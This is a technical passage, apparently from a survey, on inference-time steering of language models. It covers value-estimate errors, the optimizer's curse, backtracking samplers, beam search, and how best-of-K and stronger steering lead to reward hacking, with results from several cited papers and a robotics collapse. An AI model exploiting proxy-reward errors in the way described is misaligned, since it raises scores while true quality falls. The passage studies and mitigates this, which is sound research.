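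If the errors are independent with mean zero, $\bar\varepsilon$ averages to zero and $S$ averages to $\sum_a p_a(1-p_a)\sigma_a^2$. With

$$B=\frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_a p_a(1-p_a)\sigma_a^2,$$

the reported value is too high by $B$, the achieved value falls short of the optimum by $B$, and the gap between them is $2B$.

The two-token example at $\beta=1$ is small enough to check exactly. Both tokens are truly worth 0, so the optimum is 0:

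| Errors | Chance | Reported | Achieved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both +1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both −1 | 1/4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 0.434 | −0.328 | 0.762 |
| Average | | 0.217 | −0.164 | 0.381 |

When the errors are equal, the reported value is off by 1, but the program still chooses optimally. When they differ, the program gives the overrated token a probability of 0.88 and incurs a penalty for departing from the reference model without any benefit. The formula gives $B=0.25$, which is somewhat high because the errors are as large as $\beta$. In the three-token example, with $\beta=0.2$ and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each estimate, the optimum is 0.291. The program reports a value of about 0.302 but achieves about 0.280.

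The shortfall depends on the spread of the errors, so it can occur even when the reported value is right. Suppose there are a very large number of equally likely tokens, each followed by a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance, and $\beta=1$. The program values each token from a single rollout with an exact reward. Because of sampling error, each estimate averages 0.5 instead of the correct 0.620. The log-sum-exp over many tokens brings the reported value back to 0.620. But the program still favors tokens whose one rollout happened to succeed, although all the tokens are equally good, so it achieves only 0.509. Checking a value estimate for bias therefore does not show whether estimation errors have changed the text.

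### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the gap between estimated and actual value the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) give a short proof. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. That estimate is right on average, and the truly best option is worth at least as much as the chosen one, so on average the winning estimate is at least as high as the chosen option's true value.

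With three equally good options and independent normal errors, the average disappointment (the chosen option's estimated value minus its true value) is 0.85 standard deviations. With ten options it is 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce it, though less than the original article stated. For true values of −1, 0 and 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the article gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54 after finding a mistake in their simulation. The best option is chosen 73% of the time in that case, so wrong choices lower the average true value by at least 0.27.

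Smith and Winkler also considered two equally good options whose estimates are too high or too low by a fixed amount, which is the two-token example without a temperature. Independent errors cause disappointment there, but perfectly correlated errors cause none because shared errors cancel. Their decision maker loses nothing by picking the overrated option, since both are equally good, whereas a steered model incurs the KL penalty for preferring it.

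Their Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate toward its prior expectation and choose by the adjusted values. The steering objective is linear in the values, so the best policy given noisy estimates uses each value's average given its estimate. Suppose the true values of competing tokens are normally distributed with variance $\tau^2$ and the errors with variance $\sigma^2$. The adjustment then multiplies differences between estimates by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, which has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that fraction. If the standard deviation of the true values is twice that of the errors, the right temperature is 25% higher than the one in the objective. Ben-Haim's objection that someone has to supply those distributions applies here too.

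### How errors add up along a text

The shortfalls from each choice in a response add up. The KL divergence between two models' responses is the sum of their average divergences at each token, so if new errors occur at every position, the total grows with length.

Whether the errors are fresh depends on how well successive values agree. Write $\beta\log\hat Z(s)$ for the log-sum-exp of the estimates one token after $s$. If the program uses exact rewards for finished texts, multiplying the steering rule over a whole response gives

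$$\frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\;\propto\;\prod_{s}\frac{e^{\hat V(s)/\beta}}{\hat Z(s)},$$

where the product runs over the unfinished texts between the prompt and $y$. Each factor compares a text's own estimate with the value implied by the estimates one token later. That mismatch is the Bellman error. If it is zero everywhere, the intermediate estimates cancel.

Zhu and Lu (2026) show in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* that if every factor lies between $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $1+\varepsilon$, step-by-step steering over $T$ tokens produces a distribution within $2T\varepsilon$ of the target in total variation. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon<1/(2T)$. For a response of 1,000 tokens at $\beta=0.1$, this requires successive values to agree to within 0.00005.

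Steering may still work when a guarantee no longer applies, as an example from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) helps to show. The reference model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a response is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The ideal steered model writes *a* and *b* equally often. If the exponentiated value of every text ending in *a* is 10% too high, the steered model writes *a* with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5 at each step.

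After 100 letters, this produces about 52 a's instead of 50, while chance alone moves the count by about 5 either way. The total variation distance from the target is roughly 0.19. Zhu and Lu's bound is about 10, which is uninformative because the distance cannot exceed 1. After 10,000 letters, the expected count is 5,238 instead of 5,000, chance moves it by only about 50, and the distance is about 0.98. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt T$ until it nears its maximum. All these responses are still acceptable, so the errors change how often each text appears without lowering the reward.

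Their second example does lower it. Each token is 0 or 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and $\beta$ is one divided by the length. The value network gives each text the accurate value of that text without its last token. Every candidate for the next token therefore gets the same estimate, so steering has no effect. The program leaves the reference model unchanged and gets a soft value of 0.5, while the ideal model writes a 1 with probability 0.73 and reaches 0.620.

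Errors don't build up if the estimates are the exact soft values of some other reward. Steering then produces the ideal model for that reward, and the mismatch is no worse than the error in the reward itself, however long the text is. Training a network by regression on rollouts doesn't ensure that its estimates are consistent in this sense. Values derived from a model's own probabilities are consistent by construction, and Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why they have sometimes guided decoding better than separately trained values.

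### Deleting tokens to undo errors

In the second example, the late estimate still shows whether the previous token was good, but a program that only adds tokens can't use that information. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the program delete tokens too. Their sampler, VGB, walks through the tree of partial texts. Let $w(s)=e^{\hat V(s)/\beta}$. Half the time, VGB stays at the current text $s$. Otherwise it adds token $a$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,w(s+a)$, or deletes the last token with probability proportional to $w(s)$.

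If the estimates are consistent, the weights for all possible additions sum to $w(s)$, so the program is equally likely to add a token or delete the last one. Suppose instead that $w(s)$ is too high by a factor of $e$ and the estimates after it are correct. The program reaches $s$ too often, but once there it deletes the last token in 73% of its moves instead of 50%.

The correction is exact in the long run. Each link between a text and its one-token extension has weight equal to the extension's reference probability times its $w$. A walk of this kind spends time at each text in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished response $y$ has only one link, back to the text it extends, with weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The program therefore visits finished responses in proportion to their probability under $\pi^*$, regardless of errors in the values of unfinished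 ones. Like sequential Monte Carlo, it needs exact rewards to do this.

Rohatgi and colleagues assume that every $w(s)$ is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon_V$ of its true value. For a response of $T$ tokens, the walk then comes close to the right proportions after about $T^2(1+\varepsilon_V)^4$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. It often stops at an unfinished text and has to start again, which raises the total to about $T^3$. A known refinement of the walk brings this back to $T^2$.

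*The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026) proves that when values are known only to within a constant factor, every sampler needs nearly $T^2$ evaluations in the worst case, compared with $T$ when the values are exact. For 1,000 tokens, that means nearly a million evaluations instead of a thousand. A sampler can avoid this limit only with extra knowledge about the target distribution, such as a limited list of distributions it must belong to.

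Zhu and Lu prove a much harsher limit, that any sampler needs on the order of $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$ operations to generate $T$ tokens. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 1,000 tokens, this exceeds $10^{27}$. The two results are compatible because a Bellman error of 10% at every token can accumulate until an early estimate is wrong by a factor of $1.1^T$, which the assumption behind VGB rules out. When $\varepsilon$ is around $1/T$, the accumulated factor stays small and the required number of operations no longer grows exponentially. Sequential Monte Carlo then works in time proportional to $T^2$.

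Trained networks may not meet either condition, since each requires every estimate to be good. For errors that are small only on average over the texts $\pi^*$ writes, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result: VGB gives most of the responses $\pi^*$ is likely to write at least a reasonable fraction of their probability under $\pi^*$. The number of VGB steps the proof requires grows as $T^5$. They also show that a small mean squared error in the soft value isn't enough, by constructing estimates that are accurate by that measure but contain no information about half of the responses the ideal model would write.

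### Does backtracking help in practice?

Rohatgi and colleagues tested small models on short texts. On the three-letter task, with trained value networks and texts of 5 to 10 letters, VGB came closer to the target than step-by-step steering, and its advantage grew with length. In a second artificial task, each important choice was hard to value when the program made it but easy one token later. VGB took less running time to find correct responses on this task once the network had learned to value the easy positions but not yet the hard ones.

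They also trained a small transformer to write balanced brackets and gave it starting sequences that it usually fails to complete correctly. VGB reached combinations of accuracy and variety that neither blockwise best-of-K nor a blockwise sampler matched with up to 32 candidates per block.

VGB's advantage is smaller on ordinary code. A model with half a billion parameters wrote 1,000 valid test cases for a Python function with each method. The error in the distribution of their lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 with step-by-step steering. Step-by-step steering was slightly closer to the target on the types of object in the test cases, but the difference was within the margin of error. The share of distinct test cases was almost the same for the two methods, 37.4% and 37.0%.

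VGB generally needed more computation. The practical version also stops at the first finished response it reaches, which saves time but no longer preserves the exact proportions.

Sequential Monte Carlo runs in parallel, so it avoids VGB's long walk. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that it also tolerates value errors if the number of texts grows roughly with $T^2$. In a controlled task that varied the quality of the values, larger value errors led to larger sampling errors, as the theory predicts. On most of the MATH-500 problems, Sequential Monte Carlo with 32 texts beat best-of-32, but more accurate values did not go with more correct answers and often went with fewer. Matching $\pi^*$ is a different goal from solving problems, so removing value errors may not improve accuracy.

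### Beam search and overrated tokens

Beam search is more vulnerable to inflated values because it keeps only the highest-scoring partial texts and permanently discards the rest. It can fail even with exact soft values. In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, every response that starts with 1 gets a reward of 0.5. A response that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its second half is all zeros, and otherwise gets nothing. At a suitably small $\beta$, texts that start with 1 have higher soft values until the second half begins. For a 32-token response, beam search discards every text starting with 0 and ends with a reward of 0.5, unless it keeps more than 32,768 partial texts at a time. The ideal steered model gets an average reward of about two-thirds.

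Zhang, Yang and colleagues (*Supervised Optimism Correction*, 2025) attribute failures of ordinary beam search, which ranks texts by total log-probability and uses no reward model, to inflated values. They treat the model's logits as soft $Q$ values at temperature 1, so a token's log-probability is $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. If the values are consistent and all reward comes at the end, the log-probabilities of a text's tokens sum to the latest $Q$ minus the value of the prompt. All candidates share the same prompt, so the text with the highest latest $Q$ ranks first. Training does little to correct $Q$ values for texts unlike its examples, and an inflated $Q$ on such a text can cause beam search to discard a sound solution.

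The failures are large. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model solved 54.6% of MATH-500 with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, but 8.8% with beam search over five texts.

The remedy is an extra term in ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions,

$$-\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

with $\lambda=0.2$. It raises the implied value of every partial text in the training examples, so that beam search should prefer texts like them. These are the percentages of correct answers after fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 solutions:

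| Test | Beam search | Beam search, added loss | Greedy | Greedy, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.7 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| MATH-500 | 41.4 | 60.4 | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| Gaokao 2023 (Chinese university entrance exam) | 28.6 | 51.4 | 51.9 | 49.1 |

Across three model sizes, two training sets and three tests, the added loss improved beam search in all 18 comparisons, but by less than two points in nine of them. It lowered greedy accuracy in 12 of the 18. Much of the gain in beam search brought it back to the level of greedy decoding. MATH-500 was the only test where beam search ended clearly above what the fine-tuned model could already do without a search.

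Inflated values are one possible cause of the failures. Another is that total log-probability favors short responses, since each additional token can only lower it. The added loss may also help for a reason other than correcting values. Raising all the logits at a position by the same amount reduces this loss without changing any probability, because an error shared by all tokens cancels. But the loss's gradient raises each token's logit in proportion to its current probability, which makes likely tokens even more likely relative to unlikely ones. The accuracies can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing the logits with measured success rates could.

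## Does drawing more samples lead to more reward hacking?

It depends on what the samples are for. Choosing from more candidates (K) makes the winning score less trustworthy, and with some scorers it eventually lowers the true reward. Using more rollouts per estimate (N) usually helps, because it reduces the noise that the program would otherwise select for. Training the scorer on more examples (M) also helps, because it reduces the scorer's errors.

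### Candidates, rollouts and training examples

Suppose all K candidates are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The program picks the highest score, so the winner's average error is the expected maximum of the K errors. For any $t>0$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i\varepsilon_i]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\max_i\varepsilon_i}\big]\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\varepsilon_i}\big]\;=\;K\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

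The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logs and dividing by $t$ bounds the expected maximum by $(\log K)/t+t\sigma^2/2$. The best choice of $t$ is $\sqrt{2\log K}/\sigma$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i\varepsilon_i\big]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}.$$

The bound is nearly exact for very large K but somewhat high at ordinary sizes. With 10 candidates, the bound is $2.15\sigma$ and the true value is $1.54\sigma$. With 1,000 candidates, the bound is $3.72\sigma$ and the true value is $3.24\sigma$. Increasing the number of candidates a hundredfold therefore only roughly doubles the winner's error.

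The number of rollouts per candidate, N, affects $\sigma$. If each candidate's value is a plain average of exact rewards, quadrupling N halves the error in the winner's value, which roughly offsets the effect of going from 10 to 1,000 candidates. But if a reward model overrates everything that follows a certain opening, more rollouts from that opening reproduce the same error.

With soft values, more rollouts can also increase reward hacking, because the upward bias from noisy scores grows with N and favors tokens whose continuations have the noisiest scores. More rollouts also make the value estimates less noisy, which steers the model more effectively toward a flawed proxy reward. Both effects are limited, because at a fixed $\beta$ the steered model approaches the ideal model for the proxy reward, and further rollouts eventually make no difference. A*-PO's gains from larger N came with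 exact rewards, so they aren't evidence about either effect.

### Overestimation without hacking

A growing error in the winning score is not yet reward hacking, which requires the true reward to fall. Let the candidates' true rewards be normal with variance $\tau^2$ and their errors independent and normal with variance $\sigma^2$. If $m_K$ is the expected maximum of K standard normal numbers, the winner's score exceeds the average by $m_K\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$. True quality and error contribute to this excess in proportion to their variances:

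$$\text{true gain}=\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\,m_K,\qquad\text{error}=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\,m_K.$$

With $\tau=\sigma=1$, going from 10 to 1,000 candidates raises the true gain from 1.09 to 2.29 and raises the error by the same amount. The program's reported score becomes increasingly exaggerated, but every extra candidate still improves the output.

Errors with rare large values behave differently. Suppose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the scores are exact, except that a glitch adds a large bonus to 1% of responses, regardless of their quality. In a second case, the 1% that outscore everything else are all worthless. These are the average true rewards under best-of-K:

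| K | Average percentile of the winning score | Bonus to a random 1% | Top-scoring 1% worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With the random bonus, the true reward falls once the pool is likely to contain a lucky response, then recovers when the pool contains many and the program can pick the best of them. It never falls below 0.50, the reference model's average. When errors are independent of quality, selecting by score can't do worse on average than picking at random, because with the errors held fixed, a better response is always at least as likely to win. Selection can do worse only if the errors are related to quality, as they are in the last column.

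If soft best-of-K uses a temperature of $\beta=0.1$ and scores each response by its percentile (on a scale from 0 to 1), the true reward in the worthless-responses case settles at 0.81 as K grows, instead of falling to zero.

### Where best-of-K peaks

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the standard experiment. Human judgments are too expensive to collect for thousands of candidates, so the paper treats the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons between responses, with 10% held back for validation. The paper then trains smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and uses them as proxies.

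For best-of-K, the divergence from the reference model is $\log K-(K-1)/K$. Writing $d$ for its square root, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. They chose this formula from data with K up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for K up to 60,000. The gain peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Since the divergence grows with the log of K, the fall is slow. A proxy that peaks at 100 candidates would lose its whole gain only at about 5 million.

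The two terms may reflect two kinds of error. If the proxy's errors are independent and normal, the true gain grows roughly in proportion to $d$, which would account for the linear term. But as Gao and colleagues point out, such errors can't make the true reward fall, so the negative term needs another explanation. They expect the main cause to be responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better. They also mention non-normal noise as a possible cause, and the random-bonus case shows that it could make the true reward fall.

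They also trained models against the proxies with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used much more divergence than best-of-K for the same gain, but the relation between proxy and true reward was similar. A KL penalty mostly acted like early stopping and didn't raise the true reward available at a given divergence. A temperature can keep a program from going past the peak in true reward, but someone still has to locate that peak.

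### Can the true reward turn more than once?

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) try to find that peak. They state a theorem that, as steering gets stronger, the average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. The theorem doesn't imply that hacking must occur, although it is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

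The theorem is also stated too broadly, since it covers every bounded true reward. With the random bonus, the true reward under best-of-K rises to 0.88 at about 15 candidates, falls to 0.70 at about 175, and then rises again. The result holds if true quality, plotted against proxy score, changes direction at most once. Increasing K changes the true reward by a weighted sum of that curve's slopes, and the weights shift toward higher scores as K grows. If the curve rises and then falls, the sum can change from positive to negative only once. The random bonus violates this condition because quality rises with the score, drops where the lucky responses begin, and rises again among them.

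When there is a single peak, an algorithm called HedgeTune looks for the point where the true reward stops changing. It converts proxy scores into percentiles $u$ between 0 and 1. For best-of-K it solves

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+K\log u)\,u^{K-1}\,du=0,$$

where $r_t(u)$ is the average true reward at percentile $u$. In the worthless-responses case the solution is 9.5, and best-of-9 and best-of-10 are exactly tied for the highest true reward. For soft best-of-K the condition is that true reward and proxy percentile have zero covariance among the responses the steered model picks. While the covariance is positive, higher-scoring responses are still better on average and stronger steering helps.

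However, HedgeTune needs true rewards for a calibration sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger but slower reward model, or from a language model acting as a judge. The calibration is then only as accurate as these rewards, and the same setting may not suit new kinds of prompts.

Their main experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to generate responses, AlpacaRM (a reward model trained on human preferences) as the true reward, and 44-million-parameter Pythia models as proxies. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons with either no label noise or 25%, using four random seeds per setting. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs with noisy labels, the true reward rose and then fell as K grew, and a well-chosen K or temperature kept it at the peak. In others, the true reward fell from the start, so the best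 setting was not to steer. Errors independent of quality can't explain why the true reward fell below that of the unsteered model, so those proxies had learned something systematically wrong.

In a more artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and used a proxy reward that matched the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, whose ranking they reversed. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-K with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-K with about 50 or more candidates.

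### The worst case and pessimism

How bad can best-of-K get if all one knows about the scorer is its average accuracy? In Huang, Block and colleagues' *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), the answer is that the loss can grow as $\sqrt K$. Let $\epsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error over the reference model's responses. The proof constructs a case in which best-of-K falls short of the best available model by at least

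$$(1-e^{-3})\sqrt{K\epsilon^2/32}.$$

Suppose the error falls on a response that the reference model writes with probability about $3/K$. A set of $K$ candidates then includes that response more than 95% of the time. The value estimate can overrate a response this rare by $\epsilon\sqrt{K/3}$ without pushing the mean squared error above $\epsilon^2$, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the problem.

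No arrangement of errors can do much worse. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under a steered model $\pi$ is at most

$$\epsilon\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^2\big]}.$$

The expectation under the root is one plus the $\chi^2$ divergence. For best-of-K with no tied scores it equals $K^2/(2K-1)$, so the bound is close to $\epsilon\sqrt{K/2}$. With 100 candidates that is $7.1\epsilon$, compared with $2.5\epsilon$ when the errors are independent and normal and the candidates equally good. The bound grows as $\sqrt K$, while the independent normal case grows as $\sqrt{2\log K}$, because the bound allows for errors concentrated on the candidates most likely to be selected.

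The same inequality suggests limiting the $\chi^2$ divergence as a remedy. Huang and colleagues do this with a pessimistic sampler, which uses rejection sampling instead of returning the top-scoring response. The best model under a $\chi^2$ penalty raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, so a single extreme score has less influence than under exponential weights. Drawing more samples brings the sampler closer to this fixed target, and the guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows. However, the sampler also limits the probability of a rare response whose high score is correct.

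### More data for the scorer

Gao and colleagues found that training proxy reward models on more comparisons gave higher true rewards and less hacking, but they couldn't fit a simple formula to the relationship. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the true reward substantially, but training four times on the same data made no difference to it.

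Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a formula. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the steered model may diverge from the reference model by at most $D$, and the scorer has learned from $M$ comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

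where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit comes from the bound on a maximum derived above. M comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them relevant, and a program that knows nothing about the others can't do better than pick the best of these.

The formula implies that the divergence should grow with $\log M$. Best-of-K has a divergence of about $\log K-1$, so the useful number of candidates grows at most in proportion to M. Aouad and colleagues show that such gains are achievable using a construction in which this number grows with $\sqrt M$.

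Their theory explains why the true reward stops rising but not why it falls. Their proxy is the average true reward given the comparisons, so the proxy and the true reward are equal in expectation under any steering. Smith and Winkler recommend this adjustment against the optimizer's curse, and a scorer that made it perfectly would prevent reward hacking.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and models with 0.6 to 4 billion as proxies. They raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. They then tried K up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for M. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the tests could distinguish it from $\sqrt{\log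 M}$ only for the larger proxies. The pattern was the same when they replaced best-of-K with exponential reweighting, and when they used noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noise-free ones.

More data therefore helps only a little, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peaks are also optimistic for practical use, because finding the best K required the true reward.

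### When more candidates ruin a robot's actions

The most dramatic collapse comes from robotics. Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, steer models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements, not text. One of their comparison methods is best-of-K: the model proposes K short sequences of movements, a learned value estimate called a critic scores them, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. On a 5.5-billion-parameter model called MolmoAct2, these were the success rates in simulation:

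| Task suite | No steering | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | Predicted advantage, K = 4 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.224 to 0.446 |
| Object | 83.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.218 to 0.359 |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.253 to 0.438 |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.105 to 0.166 |

The predicted advantage is the winning score minus the average score of the candidates. It grows with the number of candidates even when every score is correct, because the maximum of a larger set tends to be higher, so its growth alone doesn't indicate reward hacking. For normally distributed scores it should rise by a factor of 1.72 between 4 and 16 candidates, and in the four suites it rose by factors of 1.58 to 1.99. But success fell as the predicted advantage rose, which does indicate reward hacking.

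The critic must have favored movements that fail, because independent noise can't explain the drop in success. All the candidates came from the unsteered model, so picking one at random each time would have left the success rate unchanged. Kim and colleagues similarly conclude that the critic is reliable only near the movements in its training data, and that taking the maximum selects unusual candidates that the critic overrates. They had already tried to prevent this by averaging ten critics and subtracting half the standard deviation of their scores.

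Best-of-4 lowered average success on MolmoAct2 from 75.0% to 4.3%, but methods that used the same critics to nudge each movement toward higher value raised it to about 76%. On two other models, the effect of best-of-K ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.6. Drawing more candidates was harmful only in combination with a particular model and critic.

### Stronger steering with the same candidates

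Stronger steering can lead to reward hacking even without more samples. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied ARGS to the language model Qwen3-8B and varied only the strength of steering, $1/\beta$, from 0.5 to 2. As the strength increased, the average score from the guiding reward model went up. But GPT-4 compared 300 responses with those of the unsteered model and rated the steered response as equal or better less than 40% of the time. There was no sign of hacking at a strength of 0.5.

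Capping the score of each candidate token at 5 reduced the damage, and capping it at 2 prevented hacking even at the higher strengths. If all scores lie between 0 and $B$, steering can change the relative probability of two tokens by a factor of at most $e^{B/\beta}$, however wrong the scores are. With $B=2$ and a strength ($1/\beta$) of 2, that factor is about 55. A cap also makes the top candidates tie. In the worthless-responses case, if scores are capped at the 90th percentile, best-of-K with many candidates returns a random response from the top tenth. Its true reward settles at 0.86, slightly higher than the best result without a cap.

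But a cap also hides real differences between good responses. When Wang and colleagues capped the rewards used in Controlled Decoding, the average reward dropped from 3.10 to 2.96, about the same as with no steering.

They therefore look for the best scores between 0 and B. Raising a response's score makes that response more likely, which improves the average quality only if the response is better than the current average. So every response above the average should get B and every response below it should get 0. The average depends on the scores, so the program has to find a threshold that equals the average it produces. Wang and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player (here, whoever supplies the scores) moves first and anticipates the other's reaction. In practice they replace the jump from 0 to B with a smooth curve.

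With ARGS, the smoothed scores raised the average reward in all four settings, for example from 3.23 to 3.33 and from 1.87 to 2.04. The same reward model guided and graded those responses, so a check with a different grader is more convincing. That grader also gave the smoothed version a higher score, 3.40 compared with 3.20. The derivation of the threshold assumes that the reward model measures quality correctly, so any protection against a wrong reward model comes from the bound B.

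Doubling the number of candidate tokens from 10 to 20 had little effect by comparison. The average reward of plain ARGS went from 3.23 to 3.20, and the time per response nearly doubled. The language model gives the added tokens low probability, and ARGS adds the model's own score to the reward, so these tokens are seldom chosen. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the rewards also did little harm. The average reward fell from 3.23 to 3.14 in one setting and rose from 3.26 to 3.31 in another. These tests make noise a less likely cause of the hacking at high strength, but they don't rule it out because they used moderate strengths.

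With Llama 3 as the reference model, Controlled Decoding barely improved on the unsteered model, and doubling the value network's training set from 10,000 to 20,000 examples made no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network's training texts differed too much from the texts it scored during decoding.

### Search in mathematics

More samples often keep helping in mathematics, where programs can check the final answer. If the checker only accepts or rejects, best-of-K returns a random accepted response, so accuracy levels off as K grows instead of falling, even if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose the reference model is right 5% of the time and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. The chance of returning a right answer then rises with K toward 84%. For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, the limit is only 9%, but drawing more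 samples still doesn't lower the chance of a right answer.

Scoring unfinished solutions is riskier. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies particle filtering, a form of sequential Monte Carlo in which a process reward model scores each partial solution. Its scores for 1,000-token openings were consistently higher than the rate at which the language model went on to reach the right answer.

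The scores are too high, and they also differ too much between openings, at a stage when there is little evidence about which will succeed. A uniform overestimate would cancel, but these differences let copies of a few texts fill the set, and the program discards solutions that might have worked. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo would partly undo this by dividing each new value by the old one. The version Giannone and colleagues describe redraws texts by their current scores alone, so a text that stays overrated keeps gaining copies.

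Their fix, entropic particle filtering, raises the temperature when the texts become too uniform. It measures the effective number of texts as $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where the weights $w_i$ sum to one. This equals K when all weights are equal and 1 when a single text has all the weight. The new temperature is

$$\frac{K}{\text{effective number}}\left(1-\frac tT\right)$$

at step $t$ of $T$. If one of 32 texts has 90% of the weight, the effective number is 1.2 and the temperature early in the solution is about 26. The program makes this adjustment only in the first half of the solution, and only when the effective number is at most half of K.

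Giannone and colleagues tested 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 texts on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They report averages over the five sizes, weighted toward small or large K. These are the percentages of correct answers on the 2025 problems with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Method | Weighted toward small K | Equal weights | Weighted toward large K |
|---|---|---|---|
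| Best-of-K | 14.9 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| Beam search | 16.8 | 16.2 | 14.2 |
| Particle filtering | 17.6 | 19.8 | 21.6 |
| Entropic particle filtering | 22.0 | 25.1 | 28.8 |

Accuracy rose with K for every method except beam search, the one most vulnerable to inflated scores. The entropic version isn't always better than ordinary particle filtering. On the 2024 problems, with the same model and equal weights, it got 21.0% and the ordinary version got 21.6%. Giannone and colleagues write that the entropic version's advantage is greatest when K is small, but in all eight of their comparisons on AIME, the advantage was larger in the averages that give more weight to large K. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little even over five runs.

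A second addition, look-ahead modulation, extends each text by one step, scores the extension and multiplies the text's weight by that score. This very short rollout checks a score before the method acts on it. On the 2025 problems with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, look-ahead modulation raised the average that favors large K from 23.1% to 27.0%, compared with 19.1% for ordinary particle filtering. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that neither addition can correct a scorer that is consistently wrong.

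### Is the log-sum-exp to blame?

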